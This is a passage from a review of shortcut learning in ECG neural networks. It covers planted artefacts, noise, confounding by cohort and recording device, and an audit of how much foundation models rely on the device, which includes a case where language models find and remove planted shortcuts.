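Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, planted less obvious artefacts in PTB-XL and gave the search to three large language models that were not told the cause. The language models could read a network's weights, run it on recordings and edit it.

The artefact appeared in 98% of training ECGs labelled as showing a recent or old heart attack and in 2% of the others. It was mains hum in one case, a calibration pulse at the start of the recording in another, and a filter that removed detail above about 20 Hz in a third. The artefact was more strongly linked to the label than in the LVH experiment. Ranking the training ECGs by the artefact alone would give an AUROC of about 0.98 for heart attack. On new ECGs, where a random half had the artefact, the networks' AUROC for heart attack was only 0.67 to 0.69. Adding or removing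 the artefact changed 75% to 91% of their heart-attack decisions.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 identified all three artefacts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash identified the hum and the pulse but not the filter. In a control case, a sound network did worse only because the patients were sicker, and none of the models wrongly reported an artefact. The models then edited the networks' weights to disable the shortcut. After the edits by Opus and GLM, the artefact changed at most 3% of heart-attack decisions, and the AUROC rose to between 0.83 and 0.86.

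The models could test their ideas by running the network on signals they had written themselves, a form of intervention that doesn't depend on a heatmap. They also had a lot of help. The prompt stated that the network did worse at a second hospital, especially for heart attacks, and that using anything that did not come from the heart was a defect. The models were also given recordings in which the link between artefact and diagnosis no longer held. Pahde and colleagues' searches did not need a second collection of this kind.

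The evidence is preliminary because each model attempted each case only once and another language model graded the diagnoses. No edit beat the best conventional correction, although the gap was at most 0.029 in AUROC and some of the conventional methods required knowing the cause.

### Noise that comes from the patient

Real ECGs contain noise from breathing, movement and loose electrodes. Most research on this noise is about robustness, which is whether a network still works when the signal is poor. Whether the network uses the noise to make a diagnosis is a separate question.

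In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) used ECGs from 2,678 people with atrial fibrillation, ST depression (a lowered stretch after the QRS complex) or a normal tracing. They filtered out as much noise as they could, then added recordings of slow baseline drift, electrode movement and motion artefact. The heartbeat signal had roughly three to ten times the power of all three kinds of noise combined. They converted lead II into images and retrained the last layers of an image network to classify them.

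Venton and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a network's positive calls that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. On scalograms, images that show the frequencies in a signal over time, a network trained on clean ECGs scored 0.79 on clean recordings and 0.65 on recordings with all three kinds of noise. A network trained and tested on noisy recordings scored 0.77. Baseline drift alone did little harm. They recommend training on noisy data if nobody knows how clean future recordings will be.

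This experiment cannot reveal a shortcut, because the researchers added noise in the same way to all three groups, so the noise did not predict the diagnosis. They noted that their filters may work differently on healthy and diseased ECGs, which could have left different amounts of noise in the three groups before they added any. They did not test whether the network used any such difference.

One of their results suggests how noise could become a shortcut. When the network trained on clean data was tested on noisy recordings, its performance fell most on normal tracings. A network that tends to mistake noise for disease makes more errors if noise is equally common in everyone. But if sicker patients have noisier recordings, perhaps because they are breathless or cannot lie still, the same tendency would raise its score.

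A more recent paper, *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), has the same limitation. It tested a system that classifies individual heartbeats by adding random noise and baseline drift at four strengths, and reported a gradual decline in performance. The test used the heartbeat positions from the noise-free recordings, so it left out any errors that noise causes in locating the beats. It also doesn't show whether noise predicted the type of heartbeat in the training data.

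The network in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (2026) found 215 of 221 noisy signals from wearable recorders and wrongly rejected 128 of 1,381 clean ones. This shows that a network can detect noise, but not that a diagnostic network relies on it.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown that natural noise differed between diagnoses and that a network used the difference. PTB-XL would allow a first test, because its curators noted which kinds of noise appear in each tracing. A researcher could count how often each kind occurs with each diagnosis, then check whether a network's score drops when the test includes only clean recordings. The researcher could also add real noise to clean recordings from healthy people and see whether the network then diagnoses disease.

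## Which study an ECG came from

Researchers often pool ECGs from several studies to collect enough cases of a disease. If the disease rate differs between the studies, the study becomes a confounder, as the hospital did in the pneumonia research. The mark a study leaves on its recordings has no known form or position, unlike noise that a researcher adds deliberately.

### Telling the studies apart

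In 2026, Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff reported in *Biomedical Signal Processing and Control* that they had trained a network to identify which cohort, or study group, an ECG came from. They used 70,075 twelve-lead ECGs from the UK Biobank, a large British study of volunteers, and from four Danish cohorts. In five-fold cross-validation, which tests each fifth of the data with a network trained on the rest, the network identified the correct cohort for 93.4% of the ECGs, with an F1 score of 77.1%.

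The F1 score is less sensitive than accuracy to differences in cohort size. The gap between the two suggests that the network recognised the larger cohorts very well and the smaller ones less reliably. The 93.4% accuracy is also hard to judge on its own, because a network that always named the largest cohort could score well if that cohort supplied most of the ECGs.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, ran a similar test on 103,438 public ECGs pooled from five sources, three Chinese, one American and one mainly German. Always guessing the largest source would have been right 42.4% of the time. A network given only the diagnoses was right 62.5% of the time, because the sources had different mixes of disease. A network given the ECG, age and sex instead was right 96.9% of the time, and adding the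 diagnoses raised this only to 97.3%.

Part of that 96.9% may come from differences in recording length. The network needed inputs of equal length, about 16 seconds, so the researchers padded the ends of shorter recordings with zeros. Recordings from one Chinese source lasted between 6 and 144 seconds, while those from another all lasted 10 seconds, so the amount of padding could have helped the network identify the source.

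Differences between collections also appear when nobody trains a network to find them. In *The Necessity of Multiple Data Sources for ECG-Based Machine Learning Models*, Plagwitz, Vogelsang and colleagues (2023) took 150 ECGs with atrial fibrillation and 150 with a normal rhythm from each of three public collections, including PTB-XL. They matched the groups for age and sex and divided each ECG by its largest voltage, so that differences in scale could not separate the collections. They then mapped the recordings with an algorithm that places similar ones close together without using their labels. The recordings grouped partly by rhythm and partly by collection. They warned that differences between collections could completely hide a disease with a subtler effect on the ECG.

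Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues could not trace their network's success to the ECG device, its software, or the participants' sex, age or other illnesses. This makes the problem harder to fix, because researchers cannot filter out or adjust for an unidentified difference. The cause could still be technical, since study records often lack detail. They may name a machine's model but not its settings, and few show exactly where staff placed the electrodes.

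### When the study gives away the diagnosis

Recognising the cohort does not always help a network predict an outcome. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues found bias only when an outcome was both hard to predict and unevenly spread across the cohorts. They compared sex, which a network can easily read from an ECG, with diabetes, which is much harder to detect. They also compared outcomes that were equally common in every cohort with outcomes that were not.

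An invented example shows why the uneven spread matters. Suppose two cohorts have 1,000 people each, and 5% of cohort A and 15% of cohort B have diabetes. A model ignores the heartbeat and scores everyone in B higher than everyone in A. The 200 people with diabetes and 1,800 without form 360,000 pairs of one case and one non-case.

| Where the case and the non-case come from | Number of pairs | Result | Credit towards the AUROC |
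|---|---|---|---|
| Case from B, non-case from A | 150 × 950 = 142,500 | Case ranked first | 142,500 |
| Both from the same cohort | 150 × 850 + 50 × 950 = 175,000 | Tie | 87,500 |
| Case from A, non-case from B | 50 × 850 = 42,500 | Non-case ranked first | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 230,000 / 360,000, or about 0.64. Within either cohort, the model's AUROC is exactly 0.5 because it gives everyone in that cohort the same score. If both cohorts had the same rate of diabetes, the pooled AUROC would also be 0.5.

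Knowing the cohort helps the network more when the outcome is hard to detect from the ECG. Suppose that the ECG itself allows an AUROC of 0.65 for diabetes within each cohort, and that the network combines this signal optimally with the cohort. If the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width, the pooled AUROC is about 0.72. For another outcome with the same rates, 5% and 15%, but an AUROC of 0.97 within each cohort, adding the cohort raises the pooled AUROC only to about 0.973, because the ECG signal already ranks almost every pair of a case and a non-case correctly.

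Many of the most ambitious uses of ECG networks involve outcomes like diabetes, which the networks detect only moderately well, so these uses are the most exposed to this kind of confounding.

### An origin classifier as a baseline

Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues recommend that researchers who pool cohorts also train a baseline network to identify which cohort each ECG came from, and use its performance to measure how strong the confounding could be. One way to do this is to replace each ECG with the disease rate of the cohort the network assigns it to, then calculate how well that rate alone predicts the disease.

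In the invented example, a perfect origin classifier would predict diabetes with an AUROC of 0.64. One that was right for 93.4% of the ECGs in each cohort would still reach about 0.62. A diabetes network with a pooled AUROC of 0.65 would be barely better than the perfect origin classifier, and might have learned almost nothing about diabetes.

However, subtracting the baseline's gain over chance from the pooled AUROC does not give the right correction, because the cohort and the real signal provide overlapping information. In the example with a real signal, the pooled AUROC was 0.72 and the cohort alone gave 0.64, which is 0.14 above chance. Subtracting 0.14 from 0.72 leaves 0.58, but the network's true AUROC within each cohort was 0.65.

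Subgroup testing within each cohort avoids this problem, but a small cohort may have too few cases for a stable estimate, in which case the baseline is more useful. Researchers can also use the baseline as a warning before they train a diagnostic network.

An origin classifier shows that an ECG contains information about its cohort, but not that a diagnostic network relies on that information. A researcher could test whether it does by reversing the link between origin and diagnosis. The comparison of equal and unequal rates, like the pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues, comes closer to such a test.

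### Heart failure from a single heartbeat

Confounding is complete when one collection supplies all the patients and another supplies all the controls. Ranking the ECGs by collection alone then gives an AUROC of 1.0, because it places every patient above every control.

Porumb, Iadanza and colleagues (2020), in *A convolutional neural network approach to detect congestive heart failure*, trained a network to detect heart failure from a single heartbeat. They used 490,505 heartbeats from public datasets and reported 100% accuracy. The patients and controls appear to come from two separate databases on PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings.

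PhysioNet's *BIDMC Congestive Heart Failure Database* contains recordings of about 20 hours each from 15 patients with severe heart failure. Its *MIT-BIH Normal Sinus Rhythm Database* (1999) contains recordings from 18 people without significant rhythm disturbances. Nearly half a million heartbeats drawn from the two databases would therefore come from only 33 people.

These two groups differ in several ways besides heart failure. Eleven of the 15 patients were men and 13 of the 18 controls were women, so sex alone would correctly classify 24 of the 33 people. Among the women, every patient was at least 54 and no control was older than 50, so age alone separates the groups.

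Both sets of recordings come from the same Boston hospital, but the patients' recordings have 250 samples per second, while *Automatic online detection of atrial fibrillation based on symbolic dynamics* lists 128 per second for the controls. The patients' recorders typically captured frequencies between about 0.1 and 40 Hz, whereas a signal with 128 samples per second can contain frequencies up to 64 Hz. Converting both sets to the same sampling rate would not necessarily remove the differences caused by the recorders and their filters.

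Splitting the data by person would not solve the problem either. It would stop the network from recognising people whose heartbeats it had already seen, but a new person's ECG from the same database would still have the same technical features. Holding out a whole database for testing would be impossible, because the remaining one would contain only patients or only controls.

Severe heart failure affects the ECG, so the network may have learned real signs of disease as well. Distinguishing very ill patients from people without significant rhythm disturbances is also easier than the task in a clinic, where many patients have mild or early disease. But differences between the databases explain a perfect score on single heartbeats at least as easily, because a recorder can leave the same mark in every beat.

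Porumb and colleagues also reported that their model identifies the parts of the heartbeat that distinguish patients from controls, and they described the tool as fully transparent. But the patients came from one database and the controls from another, so a highlighted QRS complex could reflect how the recorder filtered that sharp wave as easily as damaged heart muscle.

No published re-analysis appears to have tested this network on patients and controls from the same source. Without such a test, a shortcut is a possible but unproven explanation for the 100% accuracy.

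### Leaving out a whole source

When several sources contain both patients and controls, researchers can test more directly whether a model depends on the source. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled recordings at random, so every test recording comes from a source that also supplied training data. Leave-source-out cross-validation instead holds back one complete source at a time for testing.

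Leinonen and colleagues measured how well each kind of cross-validation predicted performance at a new source. They trained a model for 17 ECG labels on four of their five sources, estimated its AUROC with both kinds, and tested the final model on the fifth source. They repeated this with each source as the test set and calculated the error as the estimated AUROC minus the actual one, so a positive error means the estimate was too optimistic.

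| Model | Ordinary cross-validation, mean error (standard deviation) | Leave-source-out, mean error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) |
| Transformer network | 0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 (0.041) | below 0.001 (0.045) |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.068 (0.033) | 0.004 (0.026) |

Ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic for all four models. Leave-source-out validation had an average error close to zero for three of them and was slightly pessimistic for the transformer. But for the residual network, individual leave-source-out estimates often missed by more than 0.1 in either direction. The comparison also used only five sources, three of them Chinese.

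The logistic regression and decision-tree models also gave estimates that were too optimistic, although they used only 20 measurements from lead II, plus age and sex, and so had much less access to fine details of the recording. This suggests that differences between patients or labelling practices contributed to the errors, as well as shortcuts. One source used a different system of diagnostic codes, and Leinonen and colleagues had to use a statistical model to infer which of its abnormal ECGs had a normal (sinus) rhythm.

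Sex is a useful test because cardiologists at different hospitals do not disagree about how to label it. Plagwitz and colleagues trained networks on one collection and tested them on the other two. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.04 lower on the new collections for atrial fibrillation and first-degree AV block, but 0.08 lower for sex. Labelling practices can hardly explain the larger fall, so differences in the signals or the people are more likely.

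### A network that worked at four new sites

Some ECG networks do perform well on new data. Carter and colleagues tested their network for detecting a weakly pumping heart at four sites in different parts of the United States. They reported an AUROC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%.

This design avoids the main weakness of the heart-failure databases. The researchers selected people who had an ECG and a heart ultrasound within 30 days of each other in ordinary care, and used the ultrasound to determine who had a weak heart. Of the 13,960 patients, 7.9% did. Because this was an external validation on new patients, the network could not have gained its accuracy by memorising which development studies had more disease.

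The network gave a negative result for 78% of patients, of whom only 1.6% had a weak heart, compared with 30.5% of those with a positive result. Carter and colleagues suggest that a negative result could help doctors postpone an ultrasound scan when nothing else points to heart disease.

Like the hospital hold-out in Alberta, however, the validation cannot exclude shortcuts that also exist at the new sites, such as the patient's age.

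### Mixing cohorts during pretraining

Foundation models can learn where an ECG came from before they are trained on any diagnoses. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) pretrained networks on about 5.2 million ECGs from two American hospital systems, a Brazilian cohort and a hospital in Shanghai.

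They used contrastive learning, which needs no diagnostic labels. The network processes a batch of 1,024 ECGs from 512 patients, two from each. Training pulls the two ECGs of one patient together in the embedding and pushes them away from the rest of the batch. For an ECG i and its partner j, it minimises

ℓ(i,j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Each z is a list of numbers that the network derives from the embedding, sim is the cosine similarity between two such lists, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the formula distinguishes similar from dissimilar ECGs. The sum runs over all the other ECGs in the batch.

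If a batch mixes cohorts, the network can reduce this error by encoding the cohort. Both ECGs of one patient come from the same cohort, so in a batch with equal numbers from four cohorts, the network could rule out about three quarters of the other patients by cohort alone. Khattak and colleagues therefore pretrained a second network with every batch drawn from a single cohort, so that encoding the cohort would not help distinguish patients.

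They tested both networks by training a small classifier to predict sex from the embeddings of ECGs from one Boston hospital. They repeated this training ten times and applied the classifiers to ECGs from Boston and from four other collections. Two of these, the UK Biobank and PTB-XL, were not used for pretraining.

| Collection used for testing | Included in pretraining | AUROC for sex, mixed batches | AUROC for sex, single-cohort batches |
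|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Yes | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Brazil | Yes | about 0.60 | about 0.93 |
| Shanghai | Yes | about 0.65 | about 0.94 |
| UK Biobank | No | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| PTB-XL | No | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The results for age followed the same pattern. The average error for the Brazilian ECGs was about 24 years with mixed batches and about 8 years with single-cohort batches. Guessing the median age for everyone would have given an average error of about 15 years, assuming ages follow a bell curve with the spread that Khattak and colleagues report.

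The classifier collapsed on two collections that had been part of pretraining but worked well on the two that had not, the UK Biobank and PTB-XL, so testing only on those two would have missed the problem. The ordinary method of training and testing classifiers within the same collection was even more misleading. When Khattak and colleagues did this, the network with mixed batches did best, with an average AUROC of 0.955 for sex, compared with 0.924 to 0.942 for networks pretrained on one cohort.

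The cohort could not have acted as a shortcut for sex in this experiment, because the classifier's training data all came from Boston. The more likely explanation is that pretraining moved the Brazilian and Shanghai ECGs into parts of the embedding where the classifier had received no training. But training a classifier on all the cohorts together could easily create a shortcut, because the Brazilian pretraining data were 61% female, the Shanghai data were 44% female, and the embedding already separated the two cohorts.

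To look for the cause, Khattak and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. With mixed batches, most cohorts formed separate clusters, and the Brazilian ECGs split into two groups that matched two types of recording device. Ethnic groups within the Boston data did not separate. The researchers concluded that equipment was the main cause, even though they had applied the same filters and sampling rate to all the recordings. The Danish and British cohorts did not provide similar evidence of the cause, but they were different collections and may have differed for other reasons.

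A separate cluster on the map does not always mean that a classifier will fail on that cohort. With mixed batches, the UK Biobank formed its own cluster, yet the classifier trained in Boston still worked there. The clusters disappeared with single-cohort batches, but a two-dimensional map discards most of the information in the 256-number embeddings, so a classifier might still be able to identify the cohort. Training one on the new embeddings would test this. The experiment covered only age and sex, and the researchers kept the pretrained network fixed, so it is unclear how much the choice of batches would matter for diagnosing disease or after further training on a hospital's own data.

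## Which machine recorded the ECG

Khattak and colleagues found that their Brazilian ECGs split into two groups by device and attributed the split to the equipment, but Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues could not trace their network's ability to recognize cohorts to the device. Recording machines are a plausible cause of such differences because each one alters the voltages before storing them. An audit published as a preprint in September 2026 used PTB-XL to test whether a diagnostic model uses those alterations.

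### How a recorder marks the signal

A digital recorder filters the voltage from the electrodes, measures it at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to a whole number of small steps.

A high-pass filter removes slow changes from the ECG, such as the drift caused by breathing. According to *Digital DC-Reconstruction of AC-Coupled Electrophysiological Signals with a Single Inverting Filter*, digital recorders need one because the component that turns voltages into numbers accepts only a limited range, for instance ±5 millivolts. American and European standards suggest a cut-off of 0.05 Hz, or one cycle in 20 seconds. A higher cut-off gives a steadier baseline but affects the recorded heartbeat. *High-Bandpass Filters in Electrocardiography* reports that a cut-off of 0.5 Hz can distort the ST segment and the T wave.

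A first-order high-pass filter with cut-off f pulls a steady voltage back towards zero with a time constant of 1/(2πf), which is 3.2 seconds at 0.05 Hz and 0.32 seconds at 0.5 Hz. If the QRS complex were a rectangular pulse of 1 millivolt lasting 80 milliseconds, the trace just after it would be about 0.025 millivolts too low with the 0.05 Hz filter and 0.22 millivolts too low with the 0.5 Hz filter. A real QRS complex is more pointed, so the shift is smaller, but doctors look for ST depressions of only about 0.1 millivolts when they suspect a poor blood supply to the heart.

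The machine's error lowers the ST segment in leads with a mainly upward QRS complex and raises it in leads with a mainly downward one. The distortion is worse in patients with a slow heartbeat or a wide QRS complex. Because the error varies from patient to patient, researchers cannot remove it by subtracting a constant.

Most of the distortion arises because the filter delays some frequencies more than others, so the cut-off alone does not determine it. *Electrocardiogram Devices for Home Use* cites a proposed standard that would accept a cut-off of 0.67 Hz if the filter does not shift the signal's phase in this way. Of the 58 home devices the paper covers, only 26 had a published frequency range, and none had a published statement about phase.

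Low-pass filters remove fast changes in the signal, including muscle noise and mains hum at 50 or 60 Hz. A cut-off of 40 Hz removes most of this noise but raises the point where the QRS complex ends and the ST segment begins, according to *Reliable Detection of Myocardial Ischemia Using Machine Learning*. A cut-off of 150 Hz avoids this problem but leaves more noise. A single machine can produce very different signals because staff can change its settings. One General Electric surgical monitor listed in *The influence of electrocardiogram (ECG) filters* keeps frequencies from 0.05 to 100 Hz in its diagnostic mode but only 5 to 25 Hz in its strongest filter mode.

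Sampling and rounding can also help a network identify where a recording came from. The PTB-XL machines took 400 samples per second, and Wagner and colleagues later converted the recordings to 500. The conversion cannot restore frequencies above 200 Hz, the highest that 400 samples per second can represent, so a network could use their absence to tell PTB-XL from another collection, but not to tell PTB-XL's own machines apart. The published files store voltages in steps of 1 microvolt, but recordings from a machine that rounded to coarser steps would have gaps between the possible values.

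Mains hum depends on the room and wiring as well as the machine. A technical expert who checked every PTB-XL recording noted static noise or hum in 14.94% of them and baseline drift in 7.36%.

Such differences do not always harm a network's performance. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* reports that a model developed on ECGs from one vendor's information system also worked on ECGs from another vendor's, and cites similar results for heart failure and Parkinson's disease. However, a network that transfers well may still rely to some extent on the machine.

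### Why the device goes with the diagnosis

Hospitals do not assign patients to machines at random. In the earlier example, a heart hospital and a general clinic had different machines. Each machine model is also in use for a certain period, during which the patients and staff habits may change.

PTB-XL contains recordings from 11 types of device at 51 sites. At one site, 82% of the ECGs from one common device were labelled normal, compared with 29% from another. If the two devices were equally common, ranking the ECGs by device alone would detect the abnormal ones with an AUROC of about 0.77. Ranking ECGs by study also detects disease when disease rates differ between studies.

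The device may also have influenced the labels. In PTB-XL, the machine's software wrote the initial report for 31.2% of the recordings, and these automated reports became more common towards the end of the collection. Wagner and colleagues could confirm that a person had checked the annotations for only 73.7% of the recordings, which they consider a conservative estimate. If two machines use different rules for calling an ECG normal, a network can reduce its training error by recognising the machine and copying its rule.

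### Two diagnostic heads on one frozen network

In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) tested whether two foundation models rely on the recording device, using 8,888 ECGs from 7,237 patients, all recorded on the CS-12 E and the CS100 3. ECGFounder, introduced in *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings* (2024), reads all twelve leads. CLEF-Small, pretrained on ECGs from MIMIC-IV, reads a single lead.

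The auditors left both networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier, called a head, to distinguish normal from abnormal ECGs using the embeddings. For each network they trained two such heads on the same ECGs:

- The exposed head learned from the data as collected, in which the device strongly predicts the diagnosis.
- The control head learned from the same data after the auditors had weighted the ECGs so that device and diagnosis were unrelated.

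The auditors used five-fold cross-validation and kept all of a patient's ECGs in the same fold. They then carried out the audit in four steps.

### Step 1: decoding the device

The auditors trained a separate classifier to identify the device from the embedding. Because the diagnosis alone would predict the device fairly well, they measured the AUROC separately among normal and abnormal ECGs and averaged the two. The averages were 0.96 for ECGFounder and 0.90 for CLEF-Small.

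The embeddings therefore contain a lot of information related to the device, though some of it may not come from the hardware. Age and sex predicted the device with an AUROC of 0.75 within the same diagnosis, and adding the recording year raised this to 0.84.

### Step 2: reversing the link

The auditors then kept the test ECGs and both heads fixed, and changed how much each ECG counted in the AUROC. Each ECG with diagnosis y and device u received the weight

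ω ∝ π(y,u) / p(y,u)

where p is the share of test ECGs with that combination and π is the share the auditors wanted to simulate. The overall proportion of normal ECGs and of each device stayed the same. Only the link between them changed.

Suppose that two devices are equally common and that 82% of ECGs from one and 29% from the other are normal. To reverse the link between device and diagnosis, the test ECGs must be weighted as if these percentages were swapped. An abnormal ECG from the mostly normal device then gets a weight of 0.71/0.18, or about 3.9, while a normal one gets 0.29/0.82, or about 0.35. If a head labels ECGs abnormal partly because of the device, the resulting errors now count for more.

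| Model and head | AUROC, link as collected | AUROC, no link | AUROC, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder, exposed head | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.878 |
| ECGFounder, control head | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.895 |
| CLEF-Small, exposed head | 0.903 | 0.845 | 0.790 |
| CLEF-Small, control head | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.831 |

The control heads also did worse when the link between device and diagnosis was reversed, even though the two had been unrelated in their training. This may be because the device with more abnormal ECGs also recorded sicker or older patients, whose tracings look more abnormal whatever the label. Reversing the link would then make the task harder for any head.

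For this reason the auditors measure reliance by the excess vulnerability, G, which is the exposed head's loss minus the control head's:

G = [A_aligned(f_s) − A_reversed(f_s)] − [A_aligned(f_c) − A_reversed(f_c)]

A is the weighted AUROC, f_s is the exposed head, and f_c is the control head. "Aligned" means the link is as collected, and "reversed" means it runs the other way. If G is zero, reversing the link lowers the AUROC of both heads equally, so training on the linked data did not make the exposed head more dependent on the link than the control head.

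For ECGFounder, the exposed head lost 0.065 and the control head 0.041, so G was about 0.023 when calculated from the unrounded losses. For CLEF-Small, the losses were 0.113 and 0.053, so G was 0.060. The auditors had decided in advance to report reliance only if G was at least 0.01 and its 95% confidence interval lay above zero. Both models met this condition.

The exposed heads' dependence on the device lowered their scores much less when the link was absent than when it was reversed. With no link, ECGFounder's exposed head scored 0.910, which was 0.004 below its control, and CLEF-Small's was 0.011 below. A hospital where the link is equally strong but reversed is unlikely, and the auditors present the reversal as a stress test, not a forecast.

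### Step 3: removing the device component

To see whether they could correct the problem, the auditors looked for the direction in the embedding that best separates the two devices. They first subtracted the average embedding for each diagnosis so that the search would not simply find the difference between normal and abnormal. They then rescaled the remaining variation to be equal in all directions, a step known as whitening, and trained a linear classifier to identify the device. Its weights give a direction U, which they removed from every embedding h:

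T(h) = h − W⁺UUᵀW(h − μ)

W is the whitening operation, W⁺ reverses it, and μ is the average embedding after the subtraction step. UUᵀ picks out the part of an embedding that lies along U. The method resembles P-ClArC, which removed the planted noise from a network that detects thickened heart muscle, but here the auditors didn't know what the shortcut looked like in the ECG.

Both heads were unchanged. For ECGFounder, G fell by 91%, from 0.023 to 0.002. The exposed head's AUROC rose from 0.878 to 0.913 with the link reversed and fell from 0.943 to 0.911 with the link as collected, so it lost the advantage the device had given it. A new classifier could still identify the device from the remaining embedding, with an AUROC of only 0.59.

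### Step 4: checking the removal

Removing any part of an embedding could reduce G, perhaps just by damaging the exposed head. The auditors therefore repeated the removal with 100 random directions, each accounting for the same share of the variation as U. They accepted the correction only if removing U reduced G more than removing any of the random directions did.

They also required the embedding to remain useful for diagnosis. They measured this by the control head's AUROC when there was no link between device and diagnosis, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in AUROC had to be at least −0.01.

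| | ECGFounder | CLEF-Small |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for identifying the device | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| G before removal | 0.023 | 0.060 |
| G after removal | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Better than all 100 random removals | Yes | Yes |
| Change in diagnostic AUROC (95% interval) | −0.004 (−0.006 to −0.001) | −0.039 (−0.044 to −0.033) |
| Verdict | Reliance, correction accepted | Reliance, correction refused |

In CLEF-Small, the direction that identified the device also carried information about the diagnosis, so removing it made the model less accurate. After the removal, the exposed head did worse with the link as collected (0.805) than with the link reversed (0.847), whereas before it had done better with the link as collected. A new classifier could still identify the device with an AUROC of 0.83, so removing one direction left some device information in place. The auditors suggest that removing several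 directions might separate the two kinds of information, but they did not test this on CLEF-Small.

The auditors reached the third possible verdict, no reliance, for ECGFounder on two devices at another site. There the device barely predicted the diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 1.04, compared with 11 to 12 for the main pair. They reweighted the test as strongly as before, but G was only 0.00007, and they stopped the audit.

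The design almost guarantees this result, because when device and diagnosis are barely linked, the exposed and control heads learn from nearly the same data and end up nearly identical. The result is still a useful check that the reweighting does not create reliance by itself. It also shows that the verdict depends on the data used to train the head as well as on the foundation model, since the same ECGFounder network received two different verdicts.

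### A test with a known shortcut

No PTB-XL patient had the same heartbeat recorded on both machines, so nobody knows how much models trained on the ECG data truly rely on the machine. Mussabayeva and colleagues therefore tested their method on electroencephalograms, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity, where the answer was known. Software can recalculate the same recording against different reference electrodes without changing the patient or the diagnosis. They trained heads on data in which one of three references occurred more often with abnormal recordings.

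G averaged 0.20 in five networks of one kind and 0.22 in five of another. In one kind of network, changing only the reference changed the exposed head's decision for 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control head. Removing two directions from the embedding brought G to within 0.003 of zero in every network and barely affected diagnostic accuracy.

This is good evidence that the method can find and remove a strong shortcut of this kind. The ECG data are harder because the two devices recorded different patients, so a direction that separates the devices may also separate the patients.

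### Why the two models ranked in opposite orders

The device was easier to identify from ECGFounder's embedding than from CLEF-Small's, yet CLEF-Small's exposed head relied on it more. The device can be identified if some combination of the numbers in the embedding separates the devices. How much the diagnostic head relies on the device depends on the weight it gives that combination, which depends on what other information the embedding contains.

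ECGFounder uses twelve leads and CLEF-Small only one. With no link between device and diagnosis, their control heads reached AUROCs of 0.914 and 0.856, so CLEF-Small's head had more to gain from information about the device, just as knowing the cohort helps more when a disease is hard to detect. Under the assumptions of the earlier diabetes example, and with equally common devices, knowing the device with certainty would raise the AUROC from 0.914 to about 0.945 for ECGFounder and from 0.856 to about 0.91 for CLEF-Small. The auditors did not test this explanation, and the entanglement of device and diagnosis in CLEF-Small's embedding may also have contributed.

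They did find the same mismatch in a separate comparison of networks across three PTB-XL sites. They measured how well a classifier could identify the site with a quantity called linear provenance information:

LPI = (1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ q(uᵢ|hᵢ) / q₀(uᵢ) ]

Here q is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct site uᵢ given the embedding hᵢ of ECG i, q₀ is that site's share of the training data, and N is the number of test ECGs. An LPI of zero means the embedding did not help the classifier. With three equally common sites, the maximum is about 1.58 bits per ECG.

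| Network | LPI for the site (bits) | AUROC within the same site | AUROC at a different site |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERL, pretrained by matching ECGs to their reports | 0.342 | 0.892 | 0.874 |
| ECGFounder | 0.284 | 0.872 | 0.859 |
| Network trained to fill in hidden parts of the ECG | 0.007 | 0.720 | 0.706 |

The network that retained almost no information about the site did worst at a different site, because it was already poor at diagnosis within the same site. A researcher who chose the network with the lowest LPI, hoping to avoid shortcuts, would have picked the least accurate one.

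### The device also stands for the year and the patients

The main weakness of the ECG audit is that the device was linked to patient age and recording year as well as to hardware. Mussabayeva and colleagues trained an exposed and a control head on only age, sex and recording year. The heads' G was 0.061, higher than ECGFounder's and about the same as CLEF-Small's. With no ECG as input, the heads could not have used a filter or mains hum, so they relied on the device's links to age and year.

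The auditors therefore describe what ECGFounder relied on as a mixture of equipment, period and working practices, and do not claim that it was a hardware signal. Removing the influence of this mixture could still make a model safer to move between hospitals, but an engineer would not learn from it which filter to change.

They also repeated the audit on the 7,324 ECGs recorded from 1990 to 1999, a period covered by both devices. ECGFounder's G fell to 0.014, only 0.004 above that of the heads with age, sex and year. CLEF-Small's G was 0.050, which was 0.040 above theirs. This is the best evidence that CLEF-Small used something in the ECG beyond those three variables, although the comparison accounted only for linear effects of the year.

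The published years are imprecise because Wagner and colleagues shifted each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy. The recordings date from 1989 to 1996, but the published years in this analysis run to 1999. Some of the remaining difference between the devices could therefore be due to differences in the true recording date that the published years don't show.

The result was also weaker when the auditors used only the 3,147 ECGs that a person had validated. G was then 0.002 for ECGFounder and 0.006 for CLEF-Small, below the auditors' threshold of 0.01. Labels written by the machines' own software may explain some of the reliance, but the auditors did not investigate the software. The estimates are also unreliable because one combination of device and diagnosis had as few as seven ECGs in a test group.

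### The auditors trained the heads themselves

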